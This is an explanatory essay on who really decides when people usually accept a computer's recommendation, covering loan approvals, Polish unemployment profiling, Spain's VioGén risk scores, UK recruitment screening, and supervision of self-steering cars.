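# Decision support and automated decision-making: who holds the decision when a person usually accepts the system's recommendation

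## What separates supporting a decision from making it?

Many organisations use computer systems to help decide matters such as whether to lend someone money or how closely to examine an immigration application. A decision-support system gives a person information, a score or a recommendation and leaves the outcome for that person to settle. In automated decision-making, the outcome takes effect without a person settling it. (Statutory definitions vary.) The distinction becomes hard to apply when a person has the last word but nearly always agrees with the computer. People then disagree about whether the decision was made by the person, the system, the organisation that set the system up, or nobody. The same dispute arises over drivers whose cars steer themselves and people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions without a person choosing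 each step.

Suppose a bank's computer gives a loan officer 1,000 recommendations, 500 to approve a loan and 500 to refuse one. The bank sends no money or refusal letter until she gives her sign-off, a person's approval that puts a recommendation into effect. She accepts 980 of the recommendations and rejects 20. Her acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that become the final outcome unchanged, is 98 per cent. The other 20 cases are overrides, in which a person sets a final outcome that goes against the recommendation.

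The officer seems to have made the decisions. Every outcome needed her signature, she could have withheld it in any of the 1,000 cases, and in 20 of them she departed from the computer's recommendation. An applicant with a complaint will ask for her by name.

There is also a case for saying that the system decided, because its recommendation alone correctly predicts the outcome of 98 applications in 100. But accurate prediction doesn't prove influence, which is how much the outcome would have changed if the recommendation had been different or absent. An experienced officer with the same files and no computer might have reached most of the 980 outcomes that matched the recommendation.

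### The parts of a decision

A loan decision has at least seven parts, and the officer does not perform all of them, but both descriptions treat a decision as a single act.

| Part | In the loan case | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the options | Approve or refuse, with no smaller loan on offer | The bank, when it set up the system |
| Gathering evidence | Collecting income, debts and repayment history | The computer, from sources the bank chose; the officer, if she asks for more |
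| Weighing it | Turning the file into a judgement of risk | The computer; the officer too, in files she studies |
| Selecting | Picking one of the options | The computer proposes; the officer selects if she compares the options herself |
| Committing | Signing, so that the outcome takes effect | The officer |
| Carrying out | Releasing the money or sending the refusal | The bank's payment and mailing systems |
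| Answering for the result | Explaining it to the applicant, a manager or an auditor | The officer, and behind her the bank |

The officer commits in all 1,000 cases. In the 20 overrides she must also have selected the outcome, since nobody else proposed it. In the other 980, her signature is evidence only that she committed. She may have weighed the file and agreed, or she may have signed without opening it. People who say the officer decided usually mean committing, and people who say the system decided mean weighing and selecting, so they can disagree about who decided even when they agree on all the facts.

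A computer can also affect the result without proposing an outcome. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Officers gave applicants more or less scrutiny according to their level. When the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged the practice as discriminatory, the Home Office answered that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may well have been accurate about who selected each outcome and who committed to it. Yet applicants of certain nationalities faced a higher chance of refusal and a longer wait. Those differences alone do not isolate the tool's effect, because officers could have had other grounds for treating the groups differently. But closer scrutiny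 gives an officer more chances to find a reason to refuse. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

Palmiotto argues more broadly that systems of this kind split decision-making into segments without replacing the people in it, so one has to ask which segment the computer took over and for what purpose. Where to divide the process is debatable. Since 2019 the Home Office has used another tool to sort couples who register to marry into green and red categories, to look for sham marriages. A red rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. If "the decision" means the final ruling on the marriage, the tool was used well before it. If opening an intrusive investigation is also a decision, the tool supplied the recommendation, and the official who acted on it had discretion, as Palmiotto puts it, "at least formally".

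A person can also answer for the result while doing little of the rest of the work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), an American review of research needs in human factors, had already described a growing class of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The loan officer has such a job if the computer does all the weighing and she answers for all 1,000 outcomes.

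### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have tried to describe this division of labour since the 1970s. The best-known scheme comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. An operator on the surface could guide every movement of the arm or hand stretches of the work to a computer, and there were many arrangements in between. The scheme ranks them on ten levels, which run roughly as follows in the version that later writers usually reproduce:

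1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers many ways of doing the task.
3. The computer narrows them down or ranks them.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
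8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer chooses and acts without regard to the person.

The loan case is at level 5 if the officer's signature itself triggers the payment or the refusal letter, and at level 4 if she reads the recommendation and then has to issue the outcome in separate steps. Either way, a human is in the loop, meaning that nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Level 6 is the clearest example. If the bank changed its software so that every recommendation took effect at five o'clock unless the officer objected, the case would move from level 5 to level 6, though the count of 980 and 20 might stay the same.

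A single ladder of automation levels doesn't work well when a computer does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental paper on a dynamic control task, treated monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it as functions that designers can allocate separately. This was a move away from the habit of assigning a whole task to either the human or the machine.

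The standard version comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. In the loan case, the level is high for acquisition, because the computer collects the file, and for analysis, because it turns the file into an estimate of risk. The level is intermediate for the choice of action, because the system recommends one option and a person is free to take the other. For carrying out the action, the level depends on what happens after the signature. So the bank's description of its software as mere decision support rests almost entirely on the third stage.

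Neither scheme settles who decided. Two officers can use identical software, one spending twenty minutes on each file and the other signing a batch before lunch, and both have the same place on the ladder and the same profile across the four stages. The schemes classify what designers have assigned to the computer, not what a particular person does with the rest. They also leave out the managers who limited the options to two or chose the risk score at which a recommendation changes from approval to refusal, and they don't cover who is accountable for the result. These omissions are hardly a fault. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. Parasuraman and colleagues did note that automation changes people's work as well as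 reducing it. For example, an officer who used to assess applicants now assesses recommendations about them.

### Formal and real authority

Economists draw a distinction that the engineering schemes leave out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Its everyday example is a company in which shareholders have little control over the board, top executives dominate the board, and those executives approve whatever projects the divisions propose.

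In their model, a superior must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at the start. A subordinate investigates and proposes one. The superior can also investigate, which takes time and effort. If she learns what the projects are worth, she chooses the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed, and has both formal and real authority. If she learns nothing, her best course is to approve the proposal, since a project she chose without information would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps the formal right to overrule him.

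The algebra shows when she will bother to look. Let *E* be the probability that the superior informs herself and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. Let *B* be the value to her of her preferred project, and α the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. (In the simplest version, α is the probability that both prefer the same project.) Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

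*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B*.

Raising *E* therefore gains her (1 − *e*α)·*B* per unit of probability, and she investigates until the burden of further effort would exceed that gain. She investigates more when the stakes are high and less when her subordinate is diligent and shares her preferences.

In the lending example, the loan officer is in the superior's place. The computer always has a recommendation, so *e* is 1. If a thorough check would change her mind in 2 files out of 100, α is 0.98. If the right outcome is worth $1,000 to the bank and the wrong one nothing, a thorough check is worth $20 on average. When a check takes more than $20 of her time, checking every file costs the bank more than it gains. Improving the software therefore gives the officer less reason to check its recommendations, so she can gradually lose control over outcomes while her job description stays the same.

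Aghion and Tirole find that workload and urgency both lead a superior to check less. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one with little time makes only a cursory investigation. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. An officer with 1,000 files and a deadline faces both pressures.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of how much authority the officer still has. She produces 20 overrides if she studies all 1,000 files and disagrees with 2 per cent of the recommendations, but also if she studies only 100 files, disagrees with a fifth of the recommendations and signs the other 900 unread. She has real authority over every loan in the first case and over only 100 in the second. Aghion and Tirole list the number of overrulings as a possible measure of real authority, but warn that it needs correcting because subordinates withhold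 proposals they expect to be refused. A system's designers could produce a similar effect by tuning its recommendations to what officers tend to accept.

A person who signs some recommendations unread can also still be in control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from a superior's deliberate choice to leave minor matters to subordinates and step in only on important ones. An officer who signs small loans as recommended and studies the large ones has at least chosen where to use her judgement. Formal authority can also have some effect when the superior is uninformed. If some proposals would bring an outright loss, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows that his proposal is not one of them. That requires what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other party can verify. Payslips and a list of debts sent with a recommendation give the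 officer something to verify, unlike a bare score.

The theory needs some care when the subordinate is a computer. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as perks and career prospects, and much of their paper concerns how he works harder when his superior interferes less. Software has no career and does not investigate more keenly when left alone. Where its recommendations depart from what a well-informed officer would choose, the reason lies elsewhere, perhaps in faulty data, or in a target such as minimising defaults that managers set and the officer would have balanced against other things. In that last case "the system has real authority" is a loose way of speaking, since much of the effective control belongs to the managers who set the target. (Whether a machine can decide anything at all is a separate philosophical dispute.)

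Aghion and Tirole's model does not cover every kind of deference. In the model, the superior approves because she lacks information. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output, or to overlook problems it fails to flag, despite available evidence that it is wrong. A loan officer who approves a recommended loan with no means of checking the applicant's income may be acting sensibly. But if the payslip on her screen contradicts the income in the recommendation and she signs anyway, the model does not justify her approval.

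## What is left to choose for staff who work from recommendations?

Like the loan officer, job-centre counsellors in Poland, police officers in Spain and recruiters in the UK have had the right to depart from a computer's recommendation. How freely they could use that right depended largely on how much time they had for each case and how much trouble disagreeing caused them.

### Job centres in Poland

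From 2014 to 2019, counsellors in Poland's public job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by how employable they seemed. The profile limited the help a person could apply for. The first profile, for the most employable, gave access to some services, including money to start a business, and the second gave access to the widest range. The third profile covered about a third of the unemployed, and in practice most of them got nothing because job centres hardly ever ran the special programmes meant for this group.

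In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, University of Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how the sorting worked. The program needed answers to 24 questions. It took eight, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment, from the job centre's existing records. The counsellor asked the rest in an interview and ticked answers on a list that the unemployed person could not see. The program converted the answers into points and the points into a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change. The unemployed person had no right of appeal.

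Ministry officials had tuned the formula so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into the second profile and 20 per cent into each of the others. A counsellor who accepted a profile was therefore also applying the officials' decision about rationing.

The interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, more than two thirds took four minutes or less. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people.

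Counsellors had to type a justification only when they changed a profile. An on-screen warning reminded them that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. According to ministry figures published in 2015, counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, while another estimate puts the share below 4 per cent. Counsellors knew they could change a profile, and 49.3 per cent had done so at least once.

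AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, reports in *Poland* that staff were not especially fond of the program, but mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, also found staff critical of the program but reluctant to override it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that over-reliance depends on people's surroundings and not only on their psychology, where much research looks for the cause. She sorts the influences on Polish staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

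The counsellors made most of their choices before the recommendation appeared. The question about what made it difficult for the person to find work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. For a homeless person, some counsellors ticked "too much competition", some ticked a lack of job-seeking skills, and others asked further questions until they found a difficulty on the list. One approach was to make sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Conditional answers caused similar trouble. If someone would agree to a long commute for high enough pay, the counsellor had to record this as willingness or leave the box empty.

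A counsellor who can influence the answers has less need to override the result, so an acceptance rate of 99.4 per cent does not mean that the program worked alone. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes some clerks who treated the computer as the final decision-maker, some who treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. This discretion was hard for anyone else to check because the unemployed person didn't see the ticks and the system recorded only changes to the finished profile as disagreement.

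The scheme ended for reasons that had little to do with the counsellors. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the program could use, and the government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019. The state audit office had also found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination.

### Police risk scores in Spain

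Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. It started in July 2007. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the office that directs Spain's national police forces.

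*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) gives the fullest account of VioGén in use. An officer answered 35 questions, such as whether the attacker had used a weapon, and the program returned one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The officer was supposed to interview the woman, look at documents and speak to witnesses first, and so had far more to go on than the score, at least when there was time to collect it. In 2016 police interviewed Stefany González Escarraman for about five hours. Elsewhere officers were so short of time that they might not investigate fully, and in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 women.

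The risk level determines what protection a woman gets. At the low levels this is mainly follow-up calls, and at the highest it can be round-the-clock surveillance. The 2025 order lists compulsory police measures for each level, along with a personal safety plan, so an officer who accepts the score has also decided most of the protection.

Officers may disagree with the score and are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes this as a power to raise the score if they believe the risk is higher. But a higher level commits patrols and staff that a busy unit may not have.

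Officials told the New York Times that police accept Viogén's risk scores about 95 per cent of the time. AlgorithmWatch attributes the same figure to a 2014 study, and it also appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, a group critical of the system. All three sources may rest on that study, which was ten years old when the newspaper printed the figure. The figure is not reliable evidence of how often police accept scores from the version now in use.

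Accepting VioGén's scores sometimes had terrible results. Escarraman's husband had punched and choked her, but VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she asked a judge for a restraining order. Judges can act as a check on VioGén, but this one refused, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The police and the judge had both been free to reach a different conclusion, but the judge relied on the score the police had accepted. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately.

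The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment and found that 55 of them (56 per cent) had scored negligible or low. In 2024, 83 per cent of active cases were classed as facing little risk. If the proportion was similar in earlier years, women with low scores were less likely to be killed than women with higher scores, so the scores did carry information about danger, even though more than half of these deaths followed a low one. The interior ministry objects that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007. Police also gained new powers and procedures in those years, so the fall alone can't show how much the scoring contributed.

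Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén-2, which came into use in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported a major overhaul the following January, and the new police protocol took effect in mid-2025. The new model drops the lowest risk level, as El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* explains, so police can no longer rate a woman's risk as negligible. Madrid's regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid, has asked for a review of VioGén-2's risk assessments because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk. Four deaths are too few to judge a scoring system by, but they are a fair reason to examine how officers handled those cases.

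### Recruitment in the UK

*Recruitment rewired* reports evidence that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily and the work was not an audit, so it can't show how common each practice is across the country.

Employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, before anyone had met the applicant. Some tools scored CVs and written answers, while others assessed performance in psychological tests or computer games. They usually produced a score for how well the applicant suited the job, based on weights the employer had chosen for qualities such as adaptability. A hiring manager could see the scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage.

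Most of the employers called this decision support, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that many were in practice making decisions by automation alone. In one case study, the tool rates each applicant red, amber or green, and the manager can also open the applicant's answers. She is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though she clicked on each one.

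Nothing in the case study forbids the manager from advancing an applicant rated red, and she doesn't have to justify it in writing. She does have to spend time reading an application that probably won't succeed. The ICO gives neither an acceptance rate nor a time per case, but it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring applicants.

Employers' own accounts are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the costs and benefits of new guidance, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. Of these, 84 per cent said they checked the output, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and only 2 per cent said they had no oversight. The survey covered AI in general, not just hiring, so both sets of findings could be accurate. But the manager in the case study could also truthfully say that she checks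 the output, and a single question about checking would not show how differently she handles green and red applicants.

The boundary is also disputable at the other end. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, known as "kill questions", about, for example, the right to work in the UK. A wrong answer removes the applicant automatically. The ICO's *Key findings* does not count this as a decision, because the program enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. Under the broader definition given at the start, the rejection is still automated. The ICO's narrower reading makes sense when the employer legally can't hire the person. It is less convincing when the question is about a required skill or qualification, because the employer may have some freedom to waive that requirement.

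### How choice narrows before sign-off

In all these offices a person could in principle reach a different outcome, but several features of the process made this less likely before she reached the approval stage.

Staff have the least choice when cases are removed before they see them. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that an employer may reject them for scoring below a set threshold before a recruiter can review their application. The recruiter receives no recommendation about these applicants to accept or reject, so they don't appear in her record of overrides. Someone made the important choice, where to set the threshold, before the applications arrived. The ICO does not count designing a scoring model as human involvement in the individual decisions, because the designers know nothing yet about the people it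 will affect.

A ranked list leaves every case available but changes how much attention each one gets. The hiring manager can open a red application whenever she likes, but with a large pile and a limited number of interviews, she can fill every place from the top and stop. The score then affects both an applicant's chance of a proper reading and the manager's chance of discovering that the score is wrong. If she reads only green applications, she will find unsuitable people the tool rated too highly but not suitable people it rated too low.

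With a pre-filled default, the person does see the case, but an answer is already in place. The Polish program filled in a third of the questionnaire from old records and then supplied the profile. VioGén supplies a risk level, which stands unless the officer changes it. The default is harmless if the officer has formed her own view and agrees with it, but when she's tired or unsure, she can accept it without forming one. We can't tell from these cases how much of the acceptance comes from the default itself, because the same staff were also short of time and, in Poland, worried about their supervisors.

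Requiring staff to justify only their disagreements also discourages them from overriding the system. If a written justification took a Polish counsellor five minutes, changing a profile would roughly double the time she spent on an average case. It would also leave a record with her name on it, while accepting a bad profile would leave no comparable record. A counsellor who was only slightly more confident in her own view than in the computer's would still have had reason to accept the profile. The rule deters staff from acting on weak disagreements, but it also deters those with long queues from acting on some correct ones.

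Requiring a written reason for changing a profile is sensible, because a counsellor could otherwise favour people she liked, and the reason gives a supervisor something to examine. Requiring a reason for every outcome would remove the imbalance between changing a profile and accepting it, but would add the same work to cases in which nobody disagrees.

An employer might combine these features by rejecting everyone below a threshold, ranking the rest and marking the top group for interview. The manager who signs off may then have a real choice among those few people, but almost no influence over who they are.

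### Choosing from a shortlist of 20

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job. A program ranks them and passes the top 20 to a recruiter, without showing her their scores or recommending anyone. She reads all 20 applications carefully, interviews as many of the applicants as she wants and hires the one she thinks best. Her choice within the shortlist is entirely free.

The process produces one job offer and 999 rejections. The recruiter decided 20 of these outcomes, and the ranking determined the other 980. Under the ICO's approach, the same hiring round would include human decisions about the people on the shortlist and automated decisions about everyone else.

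How much the ranking affects the job offer depends on how well it matches the recruiter's judgement. Suppose one applicant would be her favourite if she read all 1,000 applications. If the ranking were unrelated to her judgement, the shortlist of 20 would have a 2 per cent chance of including that person. If the ranking were good enough to include her favourite 70 per cent of the time, she would still miss that person in 3 hiring rounds out of 10, and she couldn't tell which rounds those were.

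If the 20 applications the recruiter sees leave out the person she would have chosen from the full pool, it may not matter much, because the best of the 20 may be nearly as good. It matters more when the ranking penalises something she would have excused. If it penalises gaps in employment, for example, she may see nobody who took time off to care for a relative. She can't correct for this by reading the 20 applications more carefully.

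The employer could also change whom the recruiter hires without instructing her. If it gave adaptability more weight in the ranking and ten names on the shortlist changed, she would choose just as freely from the new list and might well hire someone else. Unlike the loan officer, she does all the selecting, but only from the candidates the ranking puts on the shortlist.

A count of overrides would not show how much the program had already narrowed a recruiter's choice. She could pass over its top-ranked applicant every time and seem very independent, even though everyone she hired came from the 2 per cent of applicants it had let through. She would have more control if she could ask to see the next 20 or search the full list, and had time to do so.

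### Why organisations design the work this way

Speed is the most obvious reason for employers to use these tools. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At five minutes an application, one person would need 833 hours to read them all, or more than 20 working weeks. Employers in the ICO's study also reported that people hired more quickly with the tools, that applicants in the final stages performed better and that new employees stayed longer, but the ICO did not study outcomes.

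Police have a stronger version of the same problem. The province of Seville gets about 20 new cases of violence against women every day, and a commander there told the New York Times that the police don't have the staff or money to protect every victim. Without VioGén, officers would still have to ration protection some other way.

Decision support saves time partly because staff read less, so an organisation that goes back to reading every case in full loses some of that saving. The ICO acknowledges this tension and lets employers choose between giving a person real influence over each decision and accepting that the decisions are automated, with the legal safeguards that requires.

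The main argument for the program in Poland was consistency. Before 2014, job centres chose among broad groups of eligible people, and critics said this led to arbitrary choices, different treatment in different places and a habit of helping the people who needed it least. The ministry presented the program as an objective replacement for counsellors' subjective views. The program applied the same formula to everyone, but two counsellors could enter different answers for the same homeless man, so his treatment could depend on which counsellor he saw. In the ICO's research on British attitudes to hiring, people accepted that automation could make choices more consistent and less biased, but they also worried that it would introduce biases of its own.

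Organisations also claim that the systems make fewer errors than unaided staff. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, told the New York Times that earlier investigations were "based on the experience of the policeman". The questionnaire plausibly helps an inexperienced officer even if he ignores the score, because it makes him ask the victim about escalating threats or the attacker's jealousy.

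The statistical case for VioGén rests on the AUC, which is the probability that the system gave a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who was not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect system 1. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* notes that doctors consider a cancer screening test good at between 0.7 and 0.9, and concludes on this basis that VioGén works. The measure shows that the scores rank women's risk better than chance would, but not that they rank it better than an experienced officer would, or that police choose the right level of protection once they have the score.

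To test the claim about errors, researchers would have to compare officers who see the score with similar officers who do not, and count both groups' mistakes. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was "among the best things available". He later told the New York Times that its effectiveness remained unclear.

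## What does a driver still decide when the car steers itself?

When a car steers itself, it acts first and the driver decides whether to intervene, often within a few seconds. If she does nothing, the car carries on, whereas a bank does not pay out a loan until the loan officer signs. The driver's inaction therefore counts as consent, whether she has judged the manoeuvre to be safe or is looking at her phone.

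On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a car that steers itself is closest to level 6, at which the computer acts unless a person vetoes its choice in time. An officer with a veto can read the recommendation first, but a driver usually has to work out from the car's movements what it is about to do, and by the time a mistake is obvious the car may already be making it. The car also makes many small corrections to steering and speed in half an hour on a motorway, and the only evidence that the driver agreed with them is that she didn't touch the controls.

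### The six SAE levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that carmakers and regulators widely use, divides driving automation into six levels based on who steers, who controls the speed and who watches the road. The driving task does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel (SAE International, 2016). A person therefore sets the destination at every level, though navigation software often picks the roads.

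| Level | What the car does | Who chooses the route | Who chooses the manoeuvre | Who chooses the moment of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Driver | Driver | Nobody; the driver is already driving |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver | Driver | Driver, at any time |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver sets the destination | Driver or car, depending on the feature; the driver supervises | Driver, who must notice the need herself |
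| 3: conditional automation | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Driver sets the destination | Car | Car, by issuing a request; the driver can also take over unasked |
| 4: high automation | Does all the driving in limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Passenger or fleet operator sets the destination | Car | Nobody needs to take over within those conditions |
| 5: full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Passenger or fleet operator sets the destination | Car | Nobody needs to take over |

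Level 2 covers cars with very different abilities. Some only stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, so the driver still decides when to overtake. With Tesla's FSD Supervised, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the driver enters a destination and starts the system, and the car then steers, brakes, picks lanes and crosses junctions for the whole journey. The system is still Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take control instantly.

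A Level 3 car might make exactly the same movements as a Level 2 car, but the driver no longer has to supervise them or notice hazards that the car has missed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American carmakers' association, explains that she does not have to watch the road or the system while a Level 3 feature is on, but must always be available to resume driving if the car issues a request. She can read a message or watch a video, and relies on the car to detect that it is reaching its limits and warn her early enough to take over.

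The driver also decides whether to switch the system on. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the SAE standard makes a Level 3 driver responsible for judging when that is appropriate. The Polish counsellors and Spanish police officers had no such choice, because their employers required them to use the program. A driver who turns on a driving aid in heavy rain has decided how the car will be driven for the next half hour, even if she makes few other decisions in that time.

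The levels describe the role designers expect a person to perform. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it. A car's level therefore can't show whether anyone was supervising it on a particular journey.

### A takeover at 110 km/h

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take over from a car at its request. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers usually detect that action when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. One analysis they cite found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from earlier research.

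A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 110 ÷ 3.6 = 30.6 metres a second. In 2.72 seconds it covers

30.6 × 2.72 ≈ 83 metres.

The car travels that distance before the driver does anything. If she then brakes hard enough to slow by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs another 67 metres to stop, for a total of 150 metres.

Some drivers need far longer. The averages in that analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, or 21 to 605 metres at this speed. A driver who has started to steer may not yet have the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The car would travel 214 metres in those 7.01 seconds.

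Liang and colleagues found that warning all drivers much earlier helps only up to a point. Drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm, and results get worse when the time allowed is unnecessarily long. They suggest that cars should predict how long each driver will need and add a margin, though they acknowledge that the idea needs more testing.

Some cars give almost no warning before the driver has to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in which the takeover requests came about half a second before the car left its lane. A driver who waited for the request would have had no realistic chance to respond, so only one who was already watching the road and had begun to doubt the car could have prevented the mistake.

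### The Volvo experiment

Drivers find it hardest to supervise a car well when it almost never makes a mistake. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each sat at the wheel of a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved aside to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

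In the first of three experiments, the researchers asked 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. The car braked for an obstacle by itself. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver began to steer before the car braked.

The other 76 drivers took part in two experiments in which the car neither braked for the obstacle nor warned them about it. Sixteen read a manual explaining that they had to supervise, and the other 60 received training on specific hazards, including objects on the road that the car would not detect. All of them got reminders if they looked away too long, and 30 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

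The reminders kept people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training but no such rule. That difference is too small to show that holding the wheel made a crash more likely, but there is no sign that it helped.

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drives more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that only drivers who reported high trust in the car had crashed. However, the drivers rated their trust afterwards, so some may have reported high trust to explain their failure to act.

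In the group of 16, five drivers hit the rubbish bag, and two of them said they had decided not to intervene. To an observer in the back seat, their inaction would have looked much the same as that of a driver who never realised there was anything to decide. This seriously weakens the idea that doing nothing is consent. The error is also harder to classify as automation bias, since a driver can see the hazard correctly and be wrong only about what the car will do next.

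The crash rate probably doesn't carry over to public roads. There was no other traffic, researchers sat in the back, and the car was a modified 2016 model. Some participants also said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Of the 76 drivers, 55 avoided the obstacle, so people can do this job, but the experiment casts doubt on the assumption that every trained and attentive driver will.

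### Newer studies of supervision

Recent research broadly supports the Volvo findings, though much of it uses driving simulators. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, published in 2026, drivers responded to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when they were supervising than when they were driving. Some delay may be unavoidable because, besides spotting the hazard, a supervising driver also has to judge whether the car is about to deal with it. If she waits to see whether it does, she has less time to act.

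Another simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less closely. That is sensible if the car is reliable enough to justify their trust, but they can only find out that it isn't by watching it.

Some people who use these systems every day describe their role as active. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with users of Tesla's FSD. One, who had monitored aircraft systems, was "always looking for it to make a mistake". Others compared the work to supervising another driver. One person used FSD 93 to 95 per cent of the time and still felt like a capable driver. These are self-reports, though, and drivers who have stopped paying attention may not notice that they have.

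Carmakers can check whether a driver is looking ahead or holding the wheel, but drivers adapt to the checks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, followed users of Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted, and some did so while still passing the system's attention checks.

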